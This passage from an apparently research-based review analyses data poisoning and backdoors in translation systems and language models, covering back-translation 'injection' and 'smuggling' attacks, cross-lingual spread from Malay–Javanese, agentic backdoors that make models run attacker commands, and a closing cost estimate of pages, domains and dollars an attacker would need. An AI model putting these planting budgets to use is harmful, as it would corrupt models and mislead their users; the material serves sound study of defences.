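The share does seem to matter for an attacker who wants to damage a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of language models and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results followed

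Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and the stage of training. This is what one would expect if competition is the explanation, because an attack on everything has all the clean text against it. Halder and colleagues did not measure the success of any targeted attack.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found something that seems to contradict the competition account. They poisoned language models that operate a computer by typing commands, so that a trigger would make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. They tried a string of rare symbols and a more ordinary trigger, file paths containing the name of a company. With 0.1 per cent of the pre-training text poisoned and clean training afterwards, the file paths worked on 92.7 per cent of test requests and the rare symbols on 10.5 per cent.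 (A request counted if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.)

An ordinary-looking trigger isn't necessarily common. The researchers invented the file paths, and ordinary web text presumably contains few examples that pair such a path with the correct command. The two triggers also reached the model differently. The paths were part of the user's request, while the symbols were in a block of background text attached to an unrelated task. The comparison shows that a rare trigger is not always the easier one, but it doesn't test a trigger with thousands of clean instances.

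Hu and colleagues' results also show that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. With 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce nonsense, the rare symbols worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests after the clean training. With 200 times as much poison, a share of 0.1 per cent, the same kind of model reached 20 per cent. These figures come from single training runs, but the difference is large. Running a specific command is more complicated than writing nonsense, and the attack had to persist through several further stages of training.

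Souly and colleagues measured the nonsense attack straight after pre-training. They also tested whether the switch to German would survive later training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut its success to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This agrees with what Xu and colleagues found when they fine-tuned poisoned translation systems on clean data. Godey and colleagues measured their success rates before any such training.

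The 250-document target that Graf and colleagues adopted for the attacker therefore has limited use for translation. It is reasonable for a made-up marker, but the data usually already contains correct translations of the words ordinary users type.

None of these studies varied the size of a translation corpus while keeping the number of clean instances fixed, which would directly separate the effect of corpus size from the effect of clean instances. Nor did any measure how many false translations of a phrase it takes to change the output of a language model that has already seen thousands of correct ones.

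## Can an attacker succeed with text in one language only?

An attacker who poisons text used for back-translation doesn't need to supply a translation, because the developer's reverse model generates it. Wang and colleagues (2021) consider this more practical than poisoning parallel text, but say the attacker must choose the sentences more carefully.

A reverse model normally translates the toxin too, so the system trains on a correct pair that insults Albert Einstein in both languages. This is a problem for the attacker, who wants the insult to appear in the translation when the German contains only the name.

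### Injection and smuggling

In what Wang and colleagues call an injection attack, the attacker adds the toxin to English sentences about the target and ignores what the reverse model does with it. This can work because a translation system writes its output one word at a time. It gives an English sentence y the probability

P(y | x) = Π P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the German sentence and yₜ is the English word at position t. Each word depends on the German and also on the English that the system has already written. If the training data often puts "reprobate" next to "Albert Einstein", the system may learn that the two belong together in English and write both when the German has only the name.

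A smuggling attack relies on the reverse model leaving the toxin out. This can happen because translation systems sometimes skip part of a sentence, an error known as under-translation. If the English-to-German model drops "reprobate", the German "Albert Einstein" is paired with the English "reprobate Albert Einstein". The developer's own software creates this false pair, whereas an attacker on parallel data would have to get it past a miner.

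Wang and colleagues illustrated the problem by using two commercial translators to translate a sentence about "reprobate Albert Einstein" into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations left out the insult, and the sixth, in French, contained a nonsensical "Nobel Prize of reprobation". They chose this example, and omissions were much rarer in their main experiments. They also observed that complex designs such as the Transformer dropped words more often than older recurrent networks did.

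### Four targets in a small training set

The first experiments used about 200,000 German–English sentence pairs from talks and the same number of English news sentences for back-translation. For each target, Wang and colleagues added 1,024 poisoned sentences to the news text, equal to about 0.5 per cent of it. They counted a translation as a success if the toxin appeared anywhere in it.

| Intended output | Clean mentions of the target | Injected sentences in which the reverse model dropped the toxin | Success of injection | Success of smuggling |
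|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "madman Van Gogh" | 14 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 21 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 77 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat earth" | 342 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Injection may have worked on Van Gogh partly because the reverse model happened to drop "madman" from about 200 of the 1,024 sentences, which gave the system about 200 false pairs against 14 clean mentions. Such omissions can't fully explain the result for "wholesome cigarette", where only about 17 sentences lost the toxin and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The repeated English phrase seems to have had its own effect, although the test for omissions was strict and may have missed some.

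"Flat earth" was much harder to inject. Both words are common, and the clean data contained "flat" 293 times, so the system had plenty of examples of how to translate each. The 2.6 per cent rate may even overstate the attack's success, because some of the 1,606 test sentences about the earth could have contained "flat" legitimately. Smuggling raised the rate to 40.1 per cent with the same number of sentences.

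Wang and colleagues describe the two attacks as similar in most of the other cases, but smuggling did worse by 18 percentage points for Einstein, which they do not explain. The advantage of smuggling was clearer with fewer sentences. With 64 sentences, injection succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time for every target, while smuggling had some success even with "flat earth". Both attacks were less efficient than poisoning parallel data. Xu and colleagues reached 65 per cent with 32 false pairs in a training set of similar size, though for a word with no clean instances.

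In a later study, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated both attacks with eight targets, again using 1,024 poisoned sentences. For single-word toxins in Czech-to-English translation, injection succeeded 38.4 per cent of the time on average and smuggling 63.8 per cent, close to the German results. They tested smuggling only with single words, because a reverse model is much less likely to drop a whole phrase. An attacker who wanted to add a longer slander would have to inject it, which worked 46.3 per cent of the time in German and 32.0 per cent in Czech.

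The choice of word also affected how often injection succeeded. The 2021 study tested twelve words, some insulting and some flattering, with Einstein as the target and 128 poisoned sentences for each word. The success rate was highest for "vile" and lowest for "dopey", and it was generally higher for words that the reverse model dropped more often.

### Ten million sentence pairs

Wang and colleagues (2021) then trained a system on 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million back-translated English news sentences. The only attack they report at this scale is "dopey Albert Einstein". Einstein appeared 724 times in the clean data.

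Injection almost completely failed. With 1,024 poisoned sentences, it succeeded on 0.7 per cent of the test sentences, or one of 139. Smuggling began to have a noticeable effect at 256 sentences. The poisoned system had a BLEU score of 33.5 and the clean one 33.1, so a general quality test would not have revealed the attack.

The paper's abstract gives the poisoning budget as 0.02 per cent of the training set, but that figure is 1,024 sentences as a share of the monolingual text alone. They make up about 0.01 per cent of all ten million training pairs. The result may also understate what an attacker could do at this scale, since "dopey" was the least effective of the twelve words in the smaller test.

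Wang and colleagues investigated how poisoned systems produced the insult by examining attention weights, which indicate how much a system draws on each source word as it writes each output word. In the large system, the weights linked "dopey" to the German name, as if it were part of the name's translation. In the small system with 1,024 poisoned sentences, the weights linked most of the phrase to punctuation or the end of the sentence. The researchers take this as evidence that the small system had memorised the phrase. They show only one test sentence, and attention weights are an imperfect guide to how a system reaches its output.

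### An attacker without the reverse model

A smuggling attacker who can't use the developer's reverse model needs a substitute that makes similar omissions. Wang and colleagues tested two substitutes against the large system. The attack was less effective with a weaker model trained on the small set of talks, but Google Translate worked nearly as well as the developer's own model.

Good translation systems of that period therefore seem to have dropped words in many of the same places, which makes smuggling a realistic black-box attack, at least if the text reaches the corpus. But the test covered only one target in one language pair, and no study has checked whether the omissions still match when the developer's reverse model is a large language model.

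### Extra weight for trusted translations

Wang and colleagues doubt that a developer could pick out the poisoned sentences with a grammar checker, a language model or a program that detects hostile wording, especially without knowing the target. They instead tried to limit the damage by repeating the trusted parallel data during training. If the developer uses each trusted pair w times, the poison's share of training is

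share = n / (w × P + M),

where n is the number of poisoned sentences, P the number of trusted pairs and M the number of back-translated ones. For the small training set, raising w from 1 to 16, the highest value tested, cuts the share from about 0.26 to 0.03 per cent.

The researchers call the result a partial defence. With enough repetition, it reduced the attacks' success but also lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points. The system still scored considerably higher than one trained only on the parallel data, which had a BLEU of 18.9. The researchers attribute most of the loss to a mismatch in subject, because the trusted pairs came from talks while the monolingual text and the test sentences were news. A developer whose trusted pairs resemble what users translate would presumably lose less.

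In the large system, using the parallel data eight times stopped injection entirely, but smuggling still succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The repetition should have given the system about 1,490 clean examples of Einstein's name and 1,024 poisoned ones, so having more clean examples than poisoned ones was not enough to prevent smuggling.

Wang and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on carefully selected clean data would be a better compromise. Xu and colleagues found that this worked against poisoned parallel data, but neither group tested it against smuggling. DOA, the filter that looks for English words with no counterpart in the source sentence, is well suited to the pairs that smuggling creates. However, it worked less well in Czech than in German and left the attack with a success rate of 32.3 per cent.

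### How common is back-translation now?

Large language models have changed how developers build translation systems, but many still use back-translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of the 36 teams in an annual translation competition used language models. Sixteen teams, including one from Yandex, reported generating synthetic data by methods "such as back-translation", so the number that used back-translation itself may be lower. Eight submissions only prompted an existing model, so there was no training step for back-translated text to poison. The monolingual data that the organisers suggested for training included text from Common Crawl.

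Meta has recently used the method on a very large scale. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of systems that covers more than 1,600 languages. Meta collected Common Crawl text in over 2,000 languages and translated it with a version of Llama 3 and with its earlier 200-language system, NLLB. One table in the paper gives about 230 million sentences after filtering, but the summary of the training data lists 135 million. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, moderately filtered synthetic data improved translation from English into low-resource languages, raising the score on ChrF++, which measures overlapping runs of characters and words, from 17.0 to 20.8. For high-resource languages the gain was smaller, from 44.7 to 46.3.

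For most of this data, the text in the other language came from the web and a model generated the English, so planted text would mainly threaten translation out of English. The developers also randomly selected at most 50,000 documents per language. A planted document would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection in a language with 50 million crawled documents, but in a very small language the developers might use every document.

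Alastruey and colleagues also varied the share of back-translated text from 5 to 75 per cent of the training data. Most groups of languages did better with more of it, but those with the least data generally did best at around 10 to 20 per cent. Giving more weight to trusted pairs might therefore lower quality only slightly for these languages. But it might not protect them well, because the only parallel data for many of them is the Bible, which contains no clean examples of a modern politician's name.

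Smaller projects also use back-translation. *BYOL* (2026) reports back-translating 497,500 English sentences to train an Inuktitut-to-English system, and 70,000 Inuktitut sentences from a web corpus for the opposite direction. *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning and Backtranslation for the WMT 25 General Translation Task* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model on back-translated Japanese text.

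According to *TransClean* (2026), other developers now use language models to generate multilingual training data directly. If a model translates trusted text into the target language, the translation system learns to produce sentences written by that model instead of sentences from the web. A planted English sentence then cannot reach the output side of the data unless the attacker has also poisoned the translating model.

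### Would better reverse models stop smuggling?

If the reverse model never omitted words, every smuggling attempt would become an injection, and injection barely worked on the large system. Better reverse models should therefore weaken the attack, but current ones still omit words.

How often translation systems add or omit text depends on the system and the language. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that human reviewers in a 2024 competition marked roughly 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of characters as wrongly added or omitted. Literary text is harder. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested eight language models on a classic Chinese novel and found omissions in less than 5.4 per cent of cases for every model. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), omissions made up 14.2 per cent of the errors in Mandarin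 translations and 21.6 per cent in Cantonese ones. For the same amount of text, the Cantonese system omitted content about five times as often as the Mandarin one.

Recent models also differ widely from one another. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and concentrated on those that differed most from existing versions. Among these, Grok 4.3 had 48 major omissions or truncations, while GPT-5.5 had nine major errors of any kind.

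These averages don't directly measure the risk, because an attacker can select the sentences in which an omission occurs. If the reverse model drops the toxin from a share q of candidate sentences, the attacker has to test about

candidates = n / q

to find n that work. For 1,024 sentences about "dopey Albert Einstein", with q at 6.8 per cent, that is about 15,000 candidates. If a better model dropped the word only once in a thousand sentences, it would be about a million. Wang and colleagues worried that attackers might run out of sentences about rarer names, but found that a language model could write more. A lower omission rate would thus make the attack more laborious without ruling it out.

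Developers could also discard back-translated pairs whose two sentences don't fully match. Alastruey and colleagues filter pairs by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, but a missing adjective may barely change that similarity. Quality-estimation models may not be reliable here either. *M²PO* (2025) reports that fluent wording often hides omissions, and that two widely used quality scores are unstable for translations that cover only part of the source.

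Language models might introduce a new kind of omission, because developers train many of them to avoid offensive language. A model that softened or dropped an insult while translating a web page would create the kind of sentence pair a smuggling attacker wants. None of these studies tested how often that happens.

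## Do low-resource languages give access to the large ones?

Many translation systems handle dozens or hundreds of languages with a single model. If an error planted in one language could spread to the others, an attacker could target German or English by planting the error in a low-resource language, where there are fewer correct sentences to outnumber and developers have fewer ways to check for it.

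### Why small languages are easier to reach

Low-resource languages have less reliable filters and fewer correct translations to outweigh the poison, and much of their existing data is so poor that bad text hardly stands out. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 samples from five public web collections. Each sample held up to 100 lines of text in one language or language pair, and 15 of the samples contained no correct sentences.

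| Collection | Kind of data | Samples | Average share correct | Samples less than half correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WikiMatrix | Parallel | 20 | 24% | 19 |
| CCAligned | Parallel | 65 | 29% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 | Parallel | 21 | 76% | 4 |
| mC4 | Monolingual | 48 | 72% | 9 |
| OSCAR | Monolingual | 51 | 87% | 11 |

These averages give every language the same weight. When Kreutzer and colleagues weighted the languages by size, the correct share rose to 54 per cent for CCAligned and 93 per cent for mC4, because the larger languages had better data. They also deliberately chose many of the smallest languages, so the table doesn't describe the collections as a whole. The collections are at least five years old, but newer ones have similar problems, such as the mislabelled Bosnian documents in HPLT 3.0.

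Some volunteers did not speak the language they were checking and used dictionaries and web searches. Kreutzer and colleagues found that these volunteers could still spot most faults, such as sentences in the wrong language or strings that were not language at all. They would have much more trouble noticing one false word in a fluent sentence pair. The volunteers also had instructions to forgive translation mistakes if the overall meaning came across, so they might have marked a poison instance as correct.

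Machine translation produced much of the text in these languages. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped the sentences in CCMatrix's sentence pairs that were translations of one another. This gave 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Of these translated sentences (not of the web), 57.1 per cent belonged to groups of three or more languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the least data belonged to groups covering 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data.

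Sentences that existed in eight or more languages were worse translations than those in only two, with average quality-estimation scores of 68.3 and 74.5. Thompson and colleagues conclude that most of them came from machine translation. When they traced some of the English sentences to their source pages, they mostly found low-quality articles, probably written to earn advertising money and then translated in bulk. The pages date from 2017 to 2020, so the figures don't cover text made with recent language models.

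Common tools can make this worse. The embedding model LASER scored machine translations about 3 points higher than human ones on a 100-point scale, so a developer who keeps only the best-scoring sentence pairs will tend to favour machine-made text. Thompson and colleagues suggest treating sentences that exist in many languages as suspect. That would remove much bulk translation, but not an attacker's page that exists in only two languages.

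### Contamination without an attacker

Small Wikipedia editions have had similar problems. In 2020, it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written thousands of articles in the Scots edition. In 2025, the administrator of the Greenlandic edition asked Wikimedia to close it, because people who did not know the language had filled it with machine translations.

These were accidents rather than attempts to cause a particular mistranslation. But the Scots articles stayed online for years, so an attacker targeting an edition with so few competent readers might not need to time an edit just before a snapshot.

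Accidental errors can be hard to distinguish from an attack by looking at the data. A translation program that gets a word wrong may repeat the error on every page it translates, so a developer who finds the same false translation thousands of times cannot be sure that anyone planted it. Audits of poor data show that small languages offer attackers an opportunity, but they are not evidence that attackers have used it.

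### From Malay–Javanese to Indonesian–English

Of the four translation studies, only the 2024 one by Wang and colleagues tested whether poison can spread from a small language pair to a large one. They trained a single system to translate in all 30 directions between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. The training data contained 98.78 million sentence pairs, of which 54.08 million were Indonesian–English and only 0.43 million were Malay–Javanese. They poisoned the Malay–Javanese data and measured the effect on other directions.

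The attack had eight targets. Among other things, the system was supposed to write "orphan" for the Indonesian word for "stage", "Tesla" for "Ford", and "Dopey Einstein" for "Einstein". For each trigger, the researchers translated 100 Wikipedia sentences and counted the translations that contained the toxin. They made the poison in three ways and trained a new system from scratch for each:

| How the researchers made the poison | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to Javanese | Malay to English | Malay to Indonesian | Indonesian to English |
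|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Put the trigger and toxin into random sentence pairs | 17.7% | 22.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Replaced the correct translation with the toxin | 39.8% | 34.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Put poisoned Indonesian–English pairs among the Malay–Javanese ones | 27.4% | 16.7% | 15.9% | 1.6% | 19.9% |

The attack succeeded on 13 to 20 per cent of the Indonesian test sentences translated into English, although nobody had altered the Indonesian–English data. Fine-tuning a published multilingual system on the poisoned data gave similar success rates, between 13.1 and 16.9 per cent. For Indonesian to English, the poisoned systems trained from scratch had BLEU scores between 33.6 and 33.9, and the clean one had 33.7, so BLEU did not reveal the attack.

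Wang and colleagues report 1,024 poison instances, but it is unclear whether this is for each target or for all eight together. The poison therefore makes up either 1.9 or 0.24 per cent of the 430,000 Malay–Javanese pairs. The paper's headline figure of less than 0.01 per cent can only be a share of the whole training set. Even so, a developer could easily miss the poison. If 1,024 of the Malay–Javanese pairs were false, a random sample of 100 would include at least one only about a fifth of the time.

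The often-quoted 20 per cent success rate comes from the third method, in which the attacker filed poisoned Indonesian–English sentences under the wrong languages. The poison was therefore still in the languages under attack, but hidden in another part of the data. Wang and colleagues consider this method less practical because language identification catches about half of the sentences. The other two methods had success rates of 13 to 14 per cent.

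Even those rates need some caution, because one toxin was "new", which could appear in a correct translation of a sentence about something old, and the main results give no rate for an unpoisoned system. They also don't include a test with the same poison placed directly in the Indonesian–English data, so we can't tell how much less often the attack succeeds when it goes through the smaller language pair.

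### How the error spreads

The six languages share one vocabulary of 256,000 words and word fragments, and the same parameters process all of them. The system receives a tag for each language, so that it knows what it is reading and what to write. Wang and colleagues describe the probability of a translated word t as

P(t | s, c, l),

where s is the source word, c its context and l the language tag. Several languages may share a spelling, and the context and tag normally tell the system how to treat it. Wang and colleagues suggest that enough poison teaches the system to ignore both and respond to the spelling alone. Indonesian and Malay have many words in common, and the toxins were English words even when they stood in a Javanese sentence. A system that had learned to answer "pentas" with "orphan" could therefore do so between Indonesian and English too.

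They did not test this explanation directly, but an experiment with Tamil supports it. They poisoned the Tamil–Javanese data, which had only 70,000 pairs, using triggers written in Tamil script. The attack succeeded nearly 90 per cent of the time from Tamil to Javanese and about 62 per cent from Tamil to English and to Indonesian. It never succeeded from English to Indonesian, because English sentences do not contain the Tamil words.

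This puts Tamil speakers at risk, because the attack affected Tamil–English translation without changing the Tamil–English data, which was about 30 times as large as the Tamil–Javanese data. But the attack spread through the trigger's spelling, not its meaning, so poisoning the Tamil word for "vaccine" would not make the system mistranslate the English or German word.

In a further test with 4,096 poison instances, Wang and colleagues compared Indonesian triggers that also exist in Malay with ones that don't. In Indonesian-to-English translation, the attack's success rate was 19.3 per cent for shared nouns and 32.0 per cent for nouns found only in Indonesian. For adjectives, the rates were 10.7 and 19.0 per cent. The researchers think clean instances limited the attack here as well, because a word that several languages use has more correct examples in the training data.

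Numbers look the same in most languages and were the hardest to attack. Attempts to change a number succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time, and attempts to add to one, such as turning 4 into 4,000, succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. Personal names are also often spelt alike across languages, so a public figure's name may be harder to attack this way than an ordinary word.

Adding more poisoned data to the low-resource pair did little to help the attack on the high-resource pair. The success rate rose with the amount of poisoned data for translation from Malay or Indonesian into Javanese, but stayed at around 20 to 30 per cent in the other directions tested.

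Developers often make small language pairs count for more during training, which also makes their poison count for more. A common method gives language pair i, with nᵢ sentence pairs, the share

shareᵢ = nᵢ^(1/T) / Σ nⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum covers all the language pairs. T is 1 if each pair keeps its natural share, and a higher value favours the small ones. With the value of 1.5 that Wang and colleagues used, Malay–Javanese would make up about 1.4 per cent of training instead of 0.4. They found that the choice of T affected the attack on Malay–Javanese but hardly changed the one on Indonesian–English. When every language pair had an equal share, the attack on Indonesian–English was at its weakest.

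Wang and colleagues only simulated scarcity. They chose Malay–Javanese because they could not easily get data for languages with very little text, and its 430,000 sentence pairs are far more than many languages have. Commercial systems may also cover hundreds of languages instead of six, and nobody has tested whether the additional languages would help the error spread or dilute it.

The human evaluation was also small. One native speaker rated 50 translations from English into Malay, and another rated 50 from English into Indonesian. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the poisoned system scored 7.6 for Malay and 7.1 for Indonesian, while the clean one scored 7.7 and 7.4. Neither speaker rated translations from Indonesian into English or from Malay into Javanese, the directions where it matters most whether the damage is visible.

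### Backdoors that cross languages in language models

If a language model links words by meaning as well as spelling, an error could spread between languages with different scripts. Researchers have studied this using backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, but their results conflict.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, fine-tuned the multilingual model BLOOM on 5,000 instructions and answers in each of twelve languages. In one or two of the languages, they added the trigger sentence "I like this topic." to a fifth of the examples and gave those examples a bad answer. They tested the model with the trigger translated into all twelve languages. In one attack, the bad answer promoted the defunct airline Pan American. Poison in Spanish and Indonesian made the promotion appear in at least 97 per cent of answers in English, French,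 Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese. The promotion appeared in at most 2 per cent of answers in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which He and colleagues say were missing from BLOOM's pre-training data.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only French examples, a fifth of them poisoned. The model then refused 99.5 per cent of reasonable requests containing the trigger, averaged over the twelve languages.

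Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, trained three models to judge how toxic a text is. They poisoned one of six languages at a time, so that the string "cf" would make the model label a neutral text as toxic. The trigger was the same in every language.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (May 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce He and colleagues' results on smaller models. They fine-tuned three models on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French, after altering 200 of the English or Chinese examples to mention McDonald's. The attack did not spread to another language in any of the 24 combinations they tested.

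| Study | Model | Trigger | Poisoned share of all fine-tuning data | Success in other languages |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | Translated sentence | 20% | 99.5% on average, French included |
| He and colleagues | BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | Translated sentence | 3.3% | 97% or more in five languages, 2% or less in five |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Gemma, 7 billion | "cf" | 3.3% | 66% on average |
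| Beniwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | "cf" | 3.3% | 11% on average |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Aya, 8 billion | "cf" | 3.3% | 1% on average |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, 1 to 4 billion | None named | 3.3% | 0% |

The averages for Beniwal and colleagues are recalculated from their results to exclude the poisoned language. Their reported averages are higher, such as 71.6 per cent for Gemma, because they include that language.

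The poisoned share can't explain the conflict, since it was the same in all but one row. Li and colleagues suspect that their models were too small to connect the languages well. In a study by He and colleagues, larger versions of BLOOM were indeed more vulnerable, and one attack succeeded almost twice as often with 7.1 billion parameters as with 560 million. But the three models that Beniwal and colleagues studied were about the same size, and their results ranged from 1 to 66 per cent. Skill in many languages isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Aya was designed for multilingual use and had the lowest rate.

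The type of model seems to matter. Gemma was highly vulnerable in both studies that tested it. Two of He and colleagues' attacks had average success rates below 12 per cent against Llama 3, partly because the model often gave the bad answer in the user's language and the researchers counted only English ones. Neither study establishes why the models differ.

The zeros that Li and colleagues found are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the English poison worked at most 1 per cent of the time even in English, so there was almost nothing to spread. The Chinese poison worked better in Chinese, so its failure to spread is more informative. Li and colleagues used only 200 poisoned examples, compared with 1,000 per poisoned language in the work of He and colleagues, and tried to insert a brand name, which He and colleagues had found harder to spread than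 a refusal.

GPT-4o, by contrast, was an easy case because its fine-tuning data was entirely French, with no correct answers in other languages to counteract the poison.

As in machine translation, an identical trigger spread across languages better than a translated one. When He and colleagues used the English trigger sentence in all twelve languages, the average attack success rate on BLOOM exceeded 95 per cent, about 35 percentage points higher than with the translated sentence.

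These studies provide less evidence about poison moving from a small language to a large one. In the closest test, He and colleagues found that Thai poison succeeded in other languages only 3.7 per cent of the time in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 95.0 per cent of the time in GPT-4o. An attack may therefore stay within one language in a model that handles that language poorly, but spread to others in a better model. Beniwal and colleagues found a one-way effect in Gemma. English poison succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time in Hindi, while Hindi poison succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time in Hindi and less than 2 per cent in any other language. Thai and Hindi both have far more text than the languages that auditors worry about most.

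All three studies planted their poison during fine-tuning, which an outsider with a website can seldom influence. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) notes that most research on backdoors in language models does the same. It examines models from Godey and colleagues, whose triggers were in the pre-training text. Those triggers make a model switch languages, which is different from carrying a false answer from one language into another. None of the three fine-tuning studies tested translation, where the trigger would be an ordinary word that the model had already seen translated correctly many times.

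## What would planting the text cost?

Xu and colleagues needed 2,048 poison instances to make a large system write "illegal immigrant" in 53 per cent of test translations. In their separate trial with web pages, the miner accepted an average of 35.2 per cent of the poison. The chain formula multiplies the number of published instances by the share that survives each step, so turning it round gives the number an attacker would have to publish:

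instances published = instances needed / (P(crawled) × P(aligned and passes filters) × P(kept in the final mix)).

If the crawler collects every page and the developer trains on everything the miner accepts, the attacker has to publish 2,048 / 0.352, or about 5,800, sentence pairs.

### A common word in a large system

The pass rate comes from only 144 poison instances, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 43 per cent. The attacker would then need to plant between 4,800 and 7,500 instances. At the measured pass rate, the number would be about 9,100 if 3,200 had to pass to outweigh all the clean instances originally in the large training set.

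How many pages this takes depends on how much poison each page holds. A page pair here means a page and its translation.

| Poison instances per page pair | Page pairs for 2,048 instances (53% success) | Page pairs for 4,096 instances (87% success) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5,819 | 11,637 |
| 10 | 582 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 59 | 117 |

Xu and colleagues say that 4,096 instances would be "highly costly" and might take dozens of web pages. Because the miner loses some instances, an attacker with 50 page pairs would need to put about 230 on each for 4,096 to get through. At 25 words per sentence, each page would have nearly 6,000 words of poison text, with illegal immigrants mentioned in every sentence. The researchers suggest putting many instances on one page in a real attack, but their trial used one per page pair. At that density, an attacker would need thousands of page pairs. Nobody has measured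 whether a miner accepts pages with many instances as readily as pages with one.

The supply of suitable sentences is limited too. Xu and colleagues searched seven public corpora, with about 105 million sentence pairs in total, for real translations to alter. They found 15,296 usable ones for "immigrant" and 256 for "help refugees", so they had to make another 4,220 for the refugee phrase by machine-translating English sentences. Real translations would therefore cover the 5,800 pairs for "immigrant", but not ten times as many.

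### A rare name

Thirty-two poison instances were generally enough for the ten names that Xu and colleagues attacked in their small training set. At the same pass rate, an attacker would have to publish 91 sentence pairs for 32 to get through. That would take 91 page pairs with one sentence pair each, ten with up to ten each, or one with all 91.

That figure may not apply to a commercial system, because a name that is rare in 197,000 sentence pairs may be fairly common in 30 million. A name with five correct translations in the small training set would have about 750 in the large one if its frequency stayed the same. In the large experiment, the attack reached 53 per cent with roughly one poison instance for every three clean ones. At that ratio, the attacker would need about 240 poison instances, or 690 published pairs. If the attack needed one poison instance for each clean one, the attacker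 would have to publish about 2,100 pairs.

A newly coined name has no correct translations in either training set, so the same small number of poison instances might still be enough in the larger one. Souly and colleagues' results with made-up markers suggest this, but no study has planted a few dozen false translations of a new name in a training set of tens of millions of pairs. The small system was also trained on each poison instance 30 times.

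### If the crawler misses most of the pages

The estimates so far use a P(crawled) of 1, which is certainly too high for a new website. The only rough guide to a realistic value is Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl, which reached 28 per cent of mapped domains. The table shows the estimates at that rate and at lower ones.

| P(crawled) | Pairs to publish, common word | Page pairs at 10 instances each | Pairs to publish, rare name in the small training set |
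|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 5,800 | 580 | 91 |
| 28% | 20,800 | 2,080 | 325 |
| 10% | 58,000 | 5,800 | 910 |
| 1% | 580,000 | 58,000 | 9,100 |
| 0.1% | 5.8 million | 580,000 | 91,000 |

The unmeasured crawl probability therefore matters far more than the uncertainty in the pass rate. One person could attack the common word in the first row, but in the last row the attack would require publishing about a fifth as many sentence pairs as the whole training set contained.

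A page and its translation are even less likely to both be in the crawl. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, both would be included only one time in a hundred. But a crawler that finds one page on a site is more likely to find its translation, so the true chance is probably between one in a hundred and one in ten.

All these numbers are averages. An attacker who plans for 2,048 poison instances but gets only half of them can expect about 16 per cent success instead of 53, so a cautious attacker would have to publish well more than the average number required.

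### What the materials cost

A website needs an address, a host and some text. Verisign (2026), which runs the .com registry, charges registrars a wholesale fee of $10.26 a year for each address and will charge $10.97 from 1 November 2026. Registrars set their own prices for the public.

Hosting can be free. Cloudflare's *Build fast sites. In record time* advertises a $0 plan with unlimited sites and bandwidth for simple pages. AWS's *Lightsail instance bundles* lists small rented servers from $5 a month, or $3.50 with only an IPv6 address.

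Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists $20 per million characters for the standard translation system, with the first 500,000 characters each month free. Google's translation language model costs about the same in total, at $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million of output.

The next table applies these prices to the attack on the common word. It assumes that every page carries the poison and 500 words of ordinary text, at six characters per word, and that the attacker's only expense for the text is translating it into the second language. It also assumes 57 crawled pages per domain, the average in Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl, and uses the November registry fee. It leaves out the free translation allowance and, at first, the chance that the crawler never finds a domain.

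| Poison instances per page pair | Domains | Domain fees for one year | Translation | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 205 | $2,250 | $370 | $2,620 |
| 10 | 21 | $230 | $50 | $280 |
| 100 | 3 | $30 | $20 | $50 |

The cheapest version costs about $60, which would also have bought control of 0.01 per cent of two large image datasets. The middle version costs about $1,000 if the crawler finds 28 per cent of the domains and $28,000 if it finds 1 per cent. A new site would probably get fewer than 57 pages into a crawl, so the attacker would also need more domains. Using free blogs would avoid the domain fees, but the host could delete the blogs.

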